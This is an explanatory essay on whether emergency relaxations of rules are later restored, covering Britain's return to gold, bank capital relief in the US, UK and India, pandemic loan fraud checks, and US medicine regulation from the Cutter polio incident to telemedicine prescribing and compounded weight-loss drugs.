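A simple repeated game models the reasoning. Suppose the emergency has ended and the government must decide whether to restore convertibility. Restoring it has a one-off cost, C. If the government restores it, lenders believe its promises from next year onwards, and their trust is worth V a year to the government. If it refuses, they never believe it again. The government values £1 next year at £d today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

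The value today of being believed is dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1−d). Restoring is therefore worthwhile when

C < dV/(1−d).

A hypothetical government has £600 million of debt that it must keep refinancing. Lenders charge it half a percentage point less if they trust it, so V is £3 million a year. Returning to gold would cost £40 million in lost output, and d is 0.95. The lenders' trust is then worth 0.95 × 3 / 0.05 = £57 million, which is more than the cost of returning, so the government restores convertibility. Small changes in these assumptions could reverse the decision.

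| Assumption | Value of being believed | Return at a cost of £40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | £57 million | Yes |
| The future matters less (d = 0.90) | £27 million | No |
| Lenders cannot verify the emergency, so a return wins back only half the saving | £28.5 million | No |
| Lenders forgive a broken promise after ten years | £22.9 million | No |

The third row assumes that lenders are suspicious. Trusting lenders may still believe there is an emergency after it has ended. The government then keeps its £3 million a year without returning to gold, and gains another £2 million for each year it puts off the £40 million cost, so it has good reason to delay until lenders lose patience. The Bank of England's postponements after 1815 fit this pattern. The Bank blamed unfavourable exchange rates, and outsiders could not easily judge how favourable the rates needed to be.

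Delay can also be sensible if it reduces the economic harm of returning. Some Americans in the 1870s wanted to leave the number of greenbacks unchanged until the economy had grown enough to need them all, which would have avoided much of the fall in prices. Similarly, the Bank Charter Act's limit came back within weeks because people no longer wanted the extra notes once a panic ended, so withdrawing them did almost no harm.

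The inequality describes when a government would want to return, but does not guarantee that it will. Ministers who expect to lose power soon would face the drawbacks of returning, while their successors would get the benefits. Bordo and Kydland also noted that in games of this kind, keeping promises is usually one of many stable outcomes. If lenders expect a government to break its word whatever it does, it gains nothing by returning.

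### Did lenders reward governments that returned?

Before 1914, returning to gold apparently let governments borrow at lower interest rates. Obstfeld and Taylor (2002), in *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard*, found that being on gold lowered the rate a country paid in London by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Italy paid over two points a year more interest than France during its first suspension of gold payments, and almost nothing extra after returning to gold. But during Italy's second suspension, the gap narrowed from two points to half a point after 1902, as the government kept its finances in order without restoring convertibility. Lenders may therefore have been rewarding careful budgeting, which also made it easier to stay on gold.

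Britain's next return to gold went badly. Britain had in effect stopped paying gold in 1914, and from 1918 its official policy was to return at the pre-war exchange rate of about $4.87 to the pound. From 1920 the Bank of England's policy pushed prices down. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor, announced the return on 28 April 1925. The economist John Maynard Keynes opposed the old rate, while most other critics objected to the falling prices needed to reach it. Britain suspended gold payments again in September 1931 and never resumed them.

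Bordo and Kydland treated Britain's painful return to gold in 1925 as evidence of its commitment, but Obstfeld and Taylor found that returning at the old rate was not enough to secure cheaper borrowing in the 1920s. Lenders also considered other signals, such as the size of a country's debt, and looked favourably on countries that had devalued before returning to gold. In terms of the inequality, Britain had a high C and a small V.

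France returned to gold in 1928 at a much lower value of the franc and stayed until 1936, five years after Britain left. This suggests that an easier, partial restoration can last longer than a full one. However, the interwar system had other weaknesses, including poor cooperation between countries, and France's policies added to the pressure on its partners.

### Creditors and voters

Governments might also have returned to gold because creditors had political power. Falling prices benefit lenders, since each pound they get back buys more. Bordo and Kydland cited the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who interpreted Britain's return in 1925 as a victory for creditors and France's devaluation as a compromise between creditors and debtors. Creditors' influence would help explain why Britain chose the old rate even though countries that devalued got good treatment from lenders. But ministers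 could not have known how lenders would respond, and the main reason they gave was to protect London's position in international finance.

A related explanation concerns who could vote. Bordo and Kydland suggested that Britain's narrow electorate before 1821 had weakened the opponents of resumption, whereas opponents in the United States, where far more men could vote, almost won. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. A government that depended on the votes of people who might lose their jobs could less credibly promise to defend the price of gold even if unemployment rose.

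This explanation fits Britain's departure from gold in 1931 better than its return in 1925, seven years after Britain widened the vote. The United States also had a broad male electorate when it completed its return. A wider vote therefore did not by itself prevent a return, though it probably made the economic cost harder for governments to ignore.

The inequality fits both explanations if C means the cost to the people whose support a government needs, but the explanations predict different behaviour. If reputation matters most, governments that expect to borrow again should return to gold sooner. If creditors' power matters most, governments that depend on creditors' support should return even when they have no plans to borrow. The British case of 1819 doesn't show which matters more, because Britain had both influential creditors and good reason to expect to need to borrow for another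 war.

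## What happened to bank capital rules and borrower checks relaxed in crises?

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with $100 of assets and $5 of capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it owns.

In a crisis, a bank that falls close to its minimum capital requirement can comply by lending less, but if many banks do that at once, the recession gets worse. Regulators therefore often let banks operate with less capital or postpone recognizing losses. In 2020 governments also dropped checks on businesses that applied for emergency loans, because the checks would have delayed the loans.

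### The US leverage ratio

Most capital rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and little or none against US government bonds, known as Treasuries. The supplementary leverage ratio does not adjust for risk. It compares a bank's highest-quality capital with all its assets, plus some commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. US regulators adopted it in 2013, after the financial crisis, as a safeguard in case the risk-based rules underestimated a danger. They added an enhanced version for the largest banks a year later, according to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025). Large banks in general had to keep the ratio at or above 3%, while the minimum was 5% for the eight largest and 6% for their bank subsidiaries.

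In March 2020 customers moved cash into banks, and the banks' reserves, their own deposits at the Federal Reserve, grew too. Treasuries were becoming hard to trade just as many investors wanted to sell them. Treasuries and reserves are about the safest assets a bank can hold, but the leverage ratio requires as much capital against them as against a risky loan. On 1 April the Federal Reserve let banks' parent companies leave both out of the calculation for a year.

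A hypothetical bank with $48 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 4.8%, below the required 5%. If $150 billion of those assets are Treasuries and reserves, the exclusion reduces its counted assets to $850 billion and raises its ratio to 5.6%. The effect across the industry was smaller than this suggests, because banks still had to meet the risk-based rules. The Federal Reserve (2020) estimated that the exclusion cut parent companies' capital requirements by about 2% in total.

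The rule included an end date. In the text reproduced by the law firm Chapman and Cutler (2020), the exclusions "terminate after the calendar quarter ending on March 31, 2021". To extend them, the Federal Reserve would have had to adopt another rule, and banks lobbied for one. In a joint letter with two other trade groups, the securities industry association SIFMA (2021) conceded that no member would fall short when the exclusions ended, but argued that heavy government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's bond purchases would make the ratio harder to meet later. This justification differed from the original one, the market turmoil of the previous spring, and had no obvious end.

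Regulators' earlier assurances also made it embarrassing to extend the exception. When Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown objected to it in June 2020, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision and the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both replied that it would expire on the date set. The Office of Senator Warren (2021) quoted those replies back to them when newspapers reported that banks were negotiating an extension. Law360's *Regulators Will Let COVID-19 Capital Relief For Banks Expire* reported that Republican lawmakers wanted an extension too. On 19 March 2021 the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that the Treasury market had stabilised and the exception would end on time. Matching relief for bank subsidiaries ended on the same day as the exception.

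Once restored, the enhanced ratio was often the requirement that determined how much capital a bank needed. Using the regulators' figures, Chapman and Cutler (2025) reported that from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, it was the determining requirement 60% of the time for seven of the eight parent companies and 87% of the time for the bank subsidiaries.

The industry also complained that when the leverage ratio determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank can swap a safe asset for a riskier one without needing more capital, so it has a reason to hold fewer Treasuries. When the Federal Reserve let the exclusion lapse, it promised to consult "shortly" on changes to the ratio. Years later, the Financial Services Forum, a bank lobby group, was still complaining in its *Leverage Capital Requirements Factsheet* that nothing had happened. Regulators proposed a change in June 2025 and adopted it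 in November.

| Period | Eight largest parent companies | Their bank subsidiaries | Treasuries and reserves counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 5% | 6% | No for parents; subsidiaries could choose to exclude them from May 2020 |
| April 2021 to March 2026 | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| From April 2026 (optional from January) | 3.5% to 4.25% | 3.5% to 4% | Yes |

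The 2026 percentages depend on a score for how much damage each bank's failure would do, and the table uses the scores for 2024.

This change, five years later, is not clearly a ratchet, because the idea is older than the pandemic. Regulators had proposed a similar cut in 2018 but never finished the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements and Treasury Market Resiliency* (2025) compares the two plans and finds that the new one reduced required capital by more. Higgs's method requires comparing the change with where the rule was already heading, and on that comparison the pandemic probably explains little of it. The pandemic did give supporters a new argument, since SIFMA's letter asked for the 2018 plan and the extension together.

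Stephen Miran, a governor of the Federal Reserve, wanted regulators to make the temporary pandemic exclusion permanent instead. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Miran (2025) argued that it makes no sense to penalise banks for holding assets that other rules require them to hold. The agencies refused because they wanted the ratio to keep treating all assets alike. But they estimated, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the exclusion would have cut capital less than their proposal and made more room for Treasuries.

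How much the 2025 rule weakens safety depends on whether one looks at the parent companies or their bank subsidiaries. Federal Reserve staff Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025), in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, estimated that capital requirements would fall by $13 billion at the parents and $219 billion at the subsidiaries. They were not very worried by the larger figure, because other rules stop the parent from paying out most of that money. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the rule, pointed out in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) that a parent does not always rescue its bank, citing the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank. He also doubted the rule's benefit, because banking groups mostly trade Treasuries through their brokerage arms, while the rule frees capital mostly in their banks.

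In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This is limited evidence that the reform has helped the bond market, because only Treasuries that banks hold for trading help it directly, and those made up a third of the $1.7 trillion that the largest banks held in 2024. The test will be whether dealers keep buying when investors next rush to sell.

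Other US capital rules are also being loosened. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes adopted or proposed by April 2026 would together reduce required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. Bowman replied that requirements would still be higher than in 2019, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*.

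### Britain's countercyclical buffer

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee makes banks build up extra capital in ordinary times so that it can let them use that capital in a downturn. This extra capital is called the countercyclical capital buffer. On 11 March 2020 the committee cut the required buffer from 1% of banks' risk-weighted lending to UK borrowers to zero. Before the pandemic, it had planned to raise the requirement to 2% by December 2020.

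Releasing a buffer differs from waiving a rule. The US leverage ratio was supposed to apply every year, and while the exclusion lasted, banks could hold less capital than its designers had thought prudent. British banks had the extra 1% only because the committee had earlier told them to set it aside for such an occasion. If the committee never released the buffer, it would work as a higher minimum, and banks would cut lending in a recession to protect it. Cutting the rate to zero in March 2020 was therefore the intended use of the buffer. The danger was that the committee would leave the rate at zero and have no buffer to release in the next downturn.

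The buffer would stay at zero until the committee acted to raise it, which is the opposite of the American arrangement. This was less risky than it sounds, because the committee sets the rate every quarter and so could not simply forget about it. LexBlog's *BoE record of the Financial Policy Committee June 2020* (2020) reports that the committee repeated that month that the speed of the return would depend on how much capital banks had lost and how well they could rebuild it while still lending. This condition left a lot to the committee's judgement, but outsiders could at least check banks' losses.

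Supervisors also tried to stop shareholders from profiting from the cut. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement by the PRA accompanying measures announced by the Financial Policy Committee* (2020) told banks not to raise dividends in response. Unlike the 10% interest rate of 1857, this condition did not make the exception expensive to keep.

In December 2021 the committee announced that the buffer rate would return to 1%, and in July 2022 that it would rise to 2% a year later. Banks normally get 12 months' notice of an increase, so restoration is slow even after the committee decides on it. The Independent's *Bank orders lenders to set aside billions for rainy day fund* valued the 2% buffer at about £22 billion. The committee went ahead with the increase to 2% despite high inflation and its view that the economy might do worse than expected. The buffer reached 2% in July 2023, about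 two years and seven months later than planned before the pandemic. It was still 2% in December 2025, according to Newsquawk's *BoE Financial Policy Committee Record*.

That month the committee also cut its benchmark for how much capital the whole banking system should have, which it has published since 2015, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. *BoE lowers capital benchmark for first time in a decade* says half of the cut is expected to come from smaller "add-ons", the extra capital that supervisors require where the standard calculations miss a risk. The Bank thinks it will need fewer add-ons once the final Basel III rules improve those calculations in January 2027. A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025) also mentions a decline in banks' systemic importance. Britain has delayed the Basel III rules, which are an international agreement, partly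 to keep in step with other countries.

The buffer was fully restored, but the benchmark cut a few years later could fairly be counted as a relaxation of total capital requirements. The cut came out of a review of the costs and benefits of capital almost six years after the 2020 emergency, so there is little reason to attribute it to that emergency. If better measurement really does replace the add-ons, half of the cut may not weaken protection at all.

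### India's renegotiated loans, 2008 to 2015

In August 2008 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued guidelines that let banks renegotiate many troubled borrowers' loans without classifying them as bad. Banks used this forbearance heavily once the global financial crisis arrived a few weeks later. The main concession had no expiry date. In 2013 the Reserve Bank announced that it would withdraw it for most loans renegotiated from April 2015.

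The Government of India's 2021 economic survey argued that India ended forbearance about four years too late. Output, exports, industrial production and lending had all recovered by 2011. The survey described forbearance as an emergency measure that India had made routine. Renegotiated loans rose from 0.74% of lending in the financial year 2007–08 to 6.94% in 2014–15.

The survey explains that banks had begun using the exception for a purpose unrelated to the crisis. They could make their accounts look better by renegotiating a loan to a firm that would never repay, then lending the firm more so that it could keep up its payments. The bank benefited every year, and its managers could hope to leave before the loan failed. The practice also inflated banks' capital ratios, which hid the evidence for ending forbearance.

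After forbearance was withdrawn and the Reserve Bank began a special inspection of banks' loans in 2015, reported bad loans rose from 4.3% of lending in 2014–15 to 7.5% a year later and 11.2% in 2017–18. These figures alone cannot show whether forbearance made more loans go bad, because they would have risen in much the same way if it had only hidden loans that were already bad.

Raghuram Rajan, who ran the Reserve Bank from 2013 to 2016, put more emphasis on lending before the crisis. He told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that banks had made many of the bad loans in 2006–2008, when growth was strong and they were too optimistic. He said slower growth and stalled government permits then ruined projects that had looked sound. On this view, forbearance delayed recognition of the bad loans but did not cause most of them. The survey criticised the 2015 inspection for missing loans that banks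 had kept from defaulting with new lending, so it was partly objecting to how the Reserve Bank had carried out the clean-up.

In *The Unholy Trinity* (2021), Anusha Chari, Lakshita Jain and Nirupama Kulkarni provide better evidence on cause by matching banks to the firms they lent to. They found that weak banks used the policy to protect firms that were insolvent, not merely short of cash. Where failing firms were common, healthy ones got less credit. These findings support the survey's claim that forbearance itself did harm, and are compatible with Rajan's point that much of the bad lending came earlier.

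The Reserve Bank took more than one attempt to restore its rules on classifying bad loans. Around 2015 it introduced several schemes that again let banks put off classifying loans as bad, and it abolished them only in February 2018. When it allowed renegotiation during the pandemic, it set stricter conditions. Borrowers had to have been no more than 30 days behind on 1 March 2020, and banks had to start the process by the end of that year and set extra money aside. In 2021 it allowed renegotiation again for individuals and small firms, until that September. In November 2025 it let exporters hurt by US tariffs postpone payments, but only those due in a four-month period. Bad loans had by then fallen to just over 2% of lending. Unlike the original exception, those made since the pandemic began were set to expire unless the Reserve Bank extended them.

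### Pandemic loans without checks

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses, and the government forgave most of the loans, on the condition that borrowers spent enough of the money on wages. Congress created the programme in March 2020 and let lenders rely on what applicants certified about themselves. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the programme, also made disaster loans directly. Congress let the SBA approve these on a credit score alone and barred it from requiring tax returns. The SBA itself dropped a rule that two employees had to approve each disaster loan.

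The exception in the wage programme could last only as long as Congress kept the programme open, and Congress extended or reopened the programme three times before the last applications in May 2021. Some checks returned before then. In December 2020 Congress again allowed the SBA to ask disaster-loan applicants for tax records, and from January 2021 the SBA ran automated checks on wage-loan applications before approving them. It stopped taking new applications for pandemic disaster loans at the end of 2021.

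In June 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion of payments were potentially fraudulent, at least 17% of the roughly $1.2 trillion paid out. That included $136 billion in disaster loans and grants and $64 billion in wage loans. The same month, the SBA estimated that about $36 billion, or 3%, was likely to be fraudulent.

Much of the gap arises because the inspector general and the SBA counted different things. The inspector general searched the records for warning signs, such as many applications from one internet address or a bank account that changed after approval. Honest applicants can trigger these, for example when two businesses share an office. The SBA counted only cases that still looked fraudulent after further review, and accused the inspector general of greatly overestimating fraud. But the SBA was judging its own programme, and its review may have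 wrongly cleared some loans. The true figure probably lies between the two, and nobody has examined enough individual loans to say where.

They also disagreed less about when the fraud happened than their totals suggest. The SBA traced 86% of its estimate to 2020, before the checks came back. This is consistent with the checks having worked, although well over half of the money also went out in 2020. However, *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) found that among the online lenders in the wage programme, the level of suspicious lending in 2021 was four times what it had been at the start. These lenders earned fees for making loans that the government guaranteed, so they had little to lose if a borrower lied. Restoring a check may not do much if lenders have no reason to care about the result.

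Britain dropped similar checks. Its first pandemic scheme for smaller firms kept credit checks and was slow, so in May 2020 the government launched Bounce Back Loans of up to £50,000, which it fully guaranteed. Applicants certified their own turnover, and lenders did not assess whether applicants could repay. Lenders still checked for money laundering and did some fraud checks. Before the launch, the head of the state-owned British Business Bank, which ran the scheme, warned ministers of very significant fraud risks and asked for a formal written order to proceed, which the business secretary gave.

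A check to stop people applying to several lenders at once was not ready until June, about a month after the launch. By then, lenders had already approved more than £20 billion of an eventual £47 billion. The scheme would have closed sooner if ministers had not extended it several times, and it ended on 31 March 2021. Its replacement, the Recovery Loan Scheme, required lenders to run their normal credit and fraud checks, so these were back within a year. It also guaranteed only 80% of each loan, which gave lenders a reason to take the checks seriously.

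The National Audit Office reported in December 2021 that officials estimated 11% of the loans, worth £4.9 billion, were fraudulent. It considered the estimate highly uncertain, and the government later lowered it.

Restoring capital rules a year or two late may do no harm, because a bank that has run down its capital can rebuild it before the next crisis. But a borrower check protects money only if it happens before the loan is paid out. The US and British governments ended these exceptions fairly quickly, but by then they had paid most of the people the checks were meant to stop, and they have been trying to recover the money since. In 2022 Congress gave US prosecutors ten years to bring fraud charges over these loans, and in January 2026 the SBA suspended about 6,900 borrowers in Minnesota over some $400 million of suspected fraud. A British government commissioner reported in December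 2025 that fraud and error across all the country's pandemic schemes had cost £10.9 billion, most of which the government had not recovered.

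## Which emergency exceptions in medicine regulation ended, and which were extended?

A check on a medicine protects people only if it happens before they use it. US regulators have loosened such checks in several emergencies since 1955. They restored some within weeks, but one has been suspended for more than six years.

### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Any virus that survived could cause polio, so the main safety control was testing each lot, or production batch, for live virus. Newsday reported that nearly 2 million children took part in the 1954 field trial. The manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's own and the federal government's each tested every lot used in the trial. Manufacturers also had to produce a run of consecutive lots without live virus to prove they had mastered the process.

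The government licensed the polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that it worked. The summer polio season was close, and parents wanted the vaccine immediately. The licensing rules dropped the triple testing and the requirement for consecutive safe lots. Manufacturers now tested their own vaccine, and the government laboratory released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. Those records covered only the lots a company wanted to sell. Cutter Laboratories, a California firm, had found live virus in other lots and did not have to report it.

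A hypothetical example shows how much the dropped requirements had improved the detection of contamination. Suppose a lot contains an average of one live virus particle per two litres, and a laboratory tests half a litre. The laboratory has a 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%, chance of finding live virus, so it would usually pass the lot. Three laboratories testing separate half-litre samples would have a 53% chance of finding it. Even with only one laboratory testing, a manufacturer whose lots were all this contaminated would have only an 8% chance of passing ten in a row.

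Reports of polio in vaccinated children were circulating by 25 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine two days later, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives. Paralysis often began in the injected limb, which helped investigators trace the cause. DocsTeach estimates that the vaccine infected 200,000 people, paralysed about 164 and killed 10. Newsday and *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a history of opposition to vaccines, also count 10 deaths but say 200 people were paralysed or disabled. Most of those paralysed had not received the vaccine but caught the virus from someone who had.

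In early May the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, halted the whole programme, including other companies' vaccine, while government scientists inspected the factories. Vaccination resumed in stages from mid-May. At the end of the month, the government began requiring manufacturers to filter out clumps in which virus could survive the formaldehyde, test larger samples and again demonstrate consistent production. It had restored the control about six weeks after dropping it, and had made it stricter in some respects.

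The dropped tests were one of several causes. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book of the same name, lists others, including manufacturers' incomplete understanding of how to kill the virus. Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the government laboratory, had found live virus in Cutter's product before licensing, but her superiors did not tell the licensing committee.

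The field trial's apparently good safety results were weak evidence that a new manufacturer would produce safe vaccine without the stricter tests. Two other companies, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly, had made the trial vaccine under those tests.

A court later ordered Cutter to compensate victims even though the company had not been negligent, according to a web history also titled *The Cutter Incident*. Vaccine makers therefore could not count on a government licence to protect them from liability, which gave them their own reason to keep testing.

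### Antibody tests

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell them for COVID-19 without its review. Companies had to check the tests' accuracy themselves, notify the agency and state on the label that the FDA had not reviewed the test. The FDA considered these tests less risky than tests for current infection, because doctors were not supposed to diagnose anyone from an antibody test alone. Officials planned to revisit the policy once they had authorised several tests.

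Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA they intended to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April the number had reached 164, Fierce Biotech reported. Some government officials promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy. But independent scientists soon found that many were inaccurate, and a House committee demanded accuracy data from the companies, according to *How is regulatory policy influencing the development and marketing of antibody testing* (Price, Sachs and colleagues, 2020).

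When few people have had a disease, even a small error rate can produce many false positives. Suppose 500 people in a town of 10,000 have had COVID-19, and an antibody test correctly identifies 90% of them and 95% of everyone else. It will give 450 correct positive results and 475 false ones, so slightly more than half of the people who test positive won't have antibodies. If the test gives a correct negative result to only 85% of the people who haven't had the disease, about three-quarters of its positive results will be false. People who trusted a false positive might have stopped taking precautions.

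The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May, after seven weeks. Two FDA officials, Shah and Shuren, announced the change in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* and described the agency's approach to testing as a balance of risks and benefits. Companies already selling tests had ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation, and the FDA published minimum accuracy standards of 90% and 95%, the figures used in the example above. Later that month, it removed more than two dozen tests from its public list.

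This only partly restored the controls, because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than ordinary clearance and companies could keep selling while the FDA considered their applications. Some of the evidence would arrive after the product was on sale, as with accelerated approval of drugs.

Nine months later, Shuren and a colleague, Timothy Stenzel, called the March policy flawed in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). In a passage quoted by MD+DI, a medical device magazine, they wrote that "knowing what we know now", they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review. They accepted that other factors might have driven the flood of tests, but said that their policy had allowed it. MedTech Dive reported that they also proposed a way to evaluate tests faster in future emergencies, so that the FDA could keep reviewing them without delaying the response.

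That proposal addresses the best argument for the March policy. In February 2020 the FDA's insistence on authorising tests for current infection had delayed testing when the country badly needed it, and officials did not want to repeat the mistake. But people who test positive for a current infection know to isolate, while antibody tests were of little immediate use to patients, so waiting a few weeks for accurate antibody tests would have done less harm.

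The FDA also set different rules for the two kinds of test, which may have mattered. The March policy let commercial manufacturers sell tests for current infection before authorisation too, but they had to apply for it within 15 business days. Shuren and Stenzel noted that events had gone differently with these tests. The deadline probably deterred companies that knew their tests would fail, although these tests were also harder to make, which would have kept some companies out anyway.

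### Hand sanitiser

Hand sanitiser is legally a drug in the United States, so its makers must normally follow the FDA's manufacturing rules. When shops ran out in March 2020, the agency let distilleries and other newcomers make it without meeting the usual quality requirements, provided they used a simple approved recipe and a standard label.

In October 2021 the FDA announced the end of its temporary hand sanitiser policy. Companies had to stop production under it by 31 December and stop distributing what they had made by 31 March 2022 (Moore, 2021, *FDA Withdraws Temporary Hand Sanitizer Policies Effective December 31, 2021*). They could continue making sanitiser under the ordinary rules. FDA's *Q&A for Industry* attributes the decision to data showing that consumers and health workers no longer had trouble getting sanitiser. The exception had lasted about 21 months, and the three extra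 months for distribution meant that companies didn't have to discard unsold stock immediately.

The FDA kept this exception for more than a year after people were harmed. In May and June 2020, 15 people in Arizona and New Mexico were poisoned after drinking sanitiser that contained methanol, a toxic alcohol, and four of them died. The FDA's policy had never permitted methanol. The agency responded by telling manufacturers to test their alcohol for it and by stopping suspect imports. It could address the danger without ending the exception because the danger came from a specific contaminant that a simple test would detect.

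Two trade groups, the American Cleaning Institute and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, also praised the withdrawal, according to the cleaning industry publication CleanLink. Their members included established manufacturers, which had followed the stricter rules while competing with newcomers that did not have to. The newcomers included distilleries, which had shown they could lobby. When the FDA tried to charge them a fee of about $14,000 at the end of 2020, they protested and the government dropped it within days. But most distilleries had a better business to return to, and by late 2021 sanitiser was plentiful and cheap.

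### Prescribing controlled drugs online

In 2008, Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which required doctors to examine patients before prescribing controlled drugs online. The law was a response to the death of Haight, an 18-year-old who overdosed on an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. It allowed several exceptions, including one for doctors who obtained a special registration from the DEA, but the DEA did not create that registration for 18 years.

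The March 2020 waiver was due to end with the public health emergency. As that date approached, the DEA proposed permanent rules that would have kept only part of the waiver. The proposals drew 38,369 public comments in a month, many asking for changes, and the DEA extended the full waiver instead.

| Decision | Exception to end | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | With the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023 | Patients could not safely visit doctors |
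| First extension, May 2023 | 11 November 2023, or a year later for existing patients | The DEA was still considering the comments |
| Second extension, October 2023 | 31 December 2024 | It needed time to consider those comments and two days of public hearings |
| Third extension, November 2024 | 31 December 2025 | The permanent rule was unfinished; patients might lose care; examinations might pile up |
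| Fourth extension, December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Patients and doctors relied on the exception; a lapse in Medicare cover had disrupted care |
| Final rule, December 2026 | 15 August 2027 | Doctors needed time to register |

The first extension came closest to restoring the examination requirement. It would have ended the exception for new patients in November 2023 and for existing patients a year later, to give them time to arrange a visit. The second extension replaced this plan before either deadline arrived. From then on, each renewal let more patients begin treatment without an examination, and the DEA cited patients' reliance on the exception as a reason to renew it again.

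In *Third Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2024), DEA said it was keeping the extension short to avoid encouraging investment in new companies that might prescribe irresponsibly. But investors had already seen two earlier extensions and could reasonably expect a fourth, which was later granted.

The evidence that ending the exception would disrupt care is reasonable but indirect. The DEA pointed to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Its pandemic rules on paying for remote appointments lapsed for 41 days from 30 September 2025. Remote visits in the traditional Medicare programme fell by 24% in the first 17 days, and by nearly 40% or more in several states. Some of those patients may have seen a doctor in person or waited, and the lapse affected payment for all kinds of care, not only for controlled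 drugs. The DEA's estimate that 16% of controlled-drug prescriptions involved no earlier examination came from an interested party's summary of unpublished data, and it doesn't show how many of those patients could have visited a doctor.

An in-person visit would have been hard for some patients. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, a Las Vegas psychiatrist told Backus (2026) about a rural patient who might have to drive six hours.

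Evidence of misuse varies by drug. It is most reassuring for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. Federal researchers found that the share of overdose deaths involving it did not rise in about the first 15 months of the exception. The evidence is more worrying for stimulants such as Adderall. In 2024 prosecutors charged two executives of Done, an online company that treated attention-deficit disorder, with arranging prescriptions for over 40 million pills, many for people who did not need them. A jury convicted both in 2025. The case shows that a company could exploit the exception on a large scale, but not how common this was among the many doctors who used it.

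The final rule partly reflects these differences. Any eligible doctor can register to prescribe lower-risk drugs remotely, including buprenorphine, but only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists and cancer doctors, can register to prescribe stimulants and strong opioids. The DEA dropped some of its stricter proposals after receiving 6,475 comments. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) explains that doctors may issue more than half of their higher-risk prescriptions remotely and need not be in the same state as the patient. Online platforms do not need to register. This omission matters because Done's offence lay in its business model, which checks on individual doctors may miss.

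Well-organised groups supported the exception throughout. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, applauded the final rule, as did the American Medical Association in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*. According to *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026), lobbyists still objected that some provisions could restrict access.

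Part of this relaxation was overdue, so not all of it shows an emergency permanently loosening a control. Congress had provided for remote prescribing by registered doctors in 2008, and in 2018 it ordered the DEA to set up the registration within a year. The expiry dates kept pressure on the DEA to finish a rule it had neglected for a decade before the pandemic, though they did not bring back the in-person examination.

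### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Compounding means preparing a drug for patients the standard product does not suit, such as those allergic to an ingredient. Because the FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale, US law restricts compounded copies of approved drugs. Ordinary pharmacies may not make them "regularly or in inordinate amounts", and larger plants, called outsourcing facilities, may not make them at all. These restrictions do not apply while the FDA lists the approved drug as in shortage.

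This exception was written for temporary gaps in supply and ends when the shortage does. In 2022, demand was enormous for two injected drugs that cause weight loss, semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound), and the FDA listed both as in shortage. Pharmacies and outsourcing facilities began making copies, which telehealth companies sold to the public for a fraction of the brands' list prices.

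The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over on 2 October 2024. A trade group for outsourcing facilities sued within a week, arguing that patients still could not get the drug and that the FDA should have consulted the public first. The agency agreed to reconsider and let copying continue in the meantime. On 19 December it again concluded that the shortage was over, and gave pharmacies 60 days and outsourcing facilities 90 days before it would act against them. On 21 February 2025 it declared the semaglutide shortage over too, with similar grace periods that ended in April and May. The trade group sued again. A federal judge in Texas refused to block either decision, and in May 2025 he upheld the one on tirzepatide, finding that the FDA could rely on the manufacturer's supply data.

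The exit condition worked on paper. The FDA applied the test in the law, the courts upheld it, and the ban on copies was back in force within about eight months of the first announcement. But copying continued, and Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, estimated in August 2025 that about a million Americans were still using compounded versions. The company had a commercial interest in the issue, but an independent count is difficult because ordinary pharmacies do not have to report to the FDA how much they compound.

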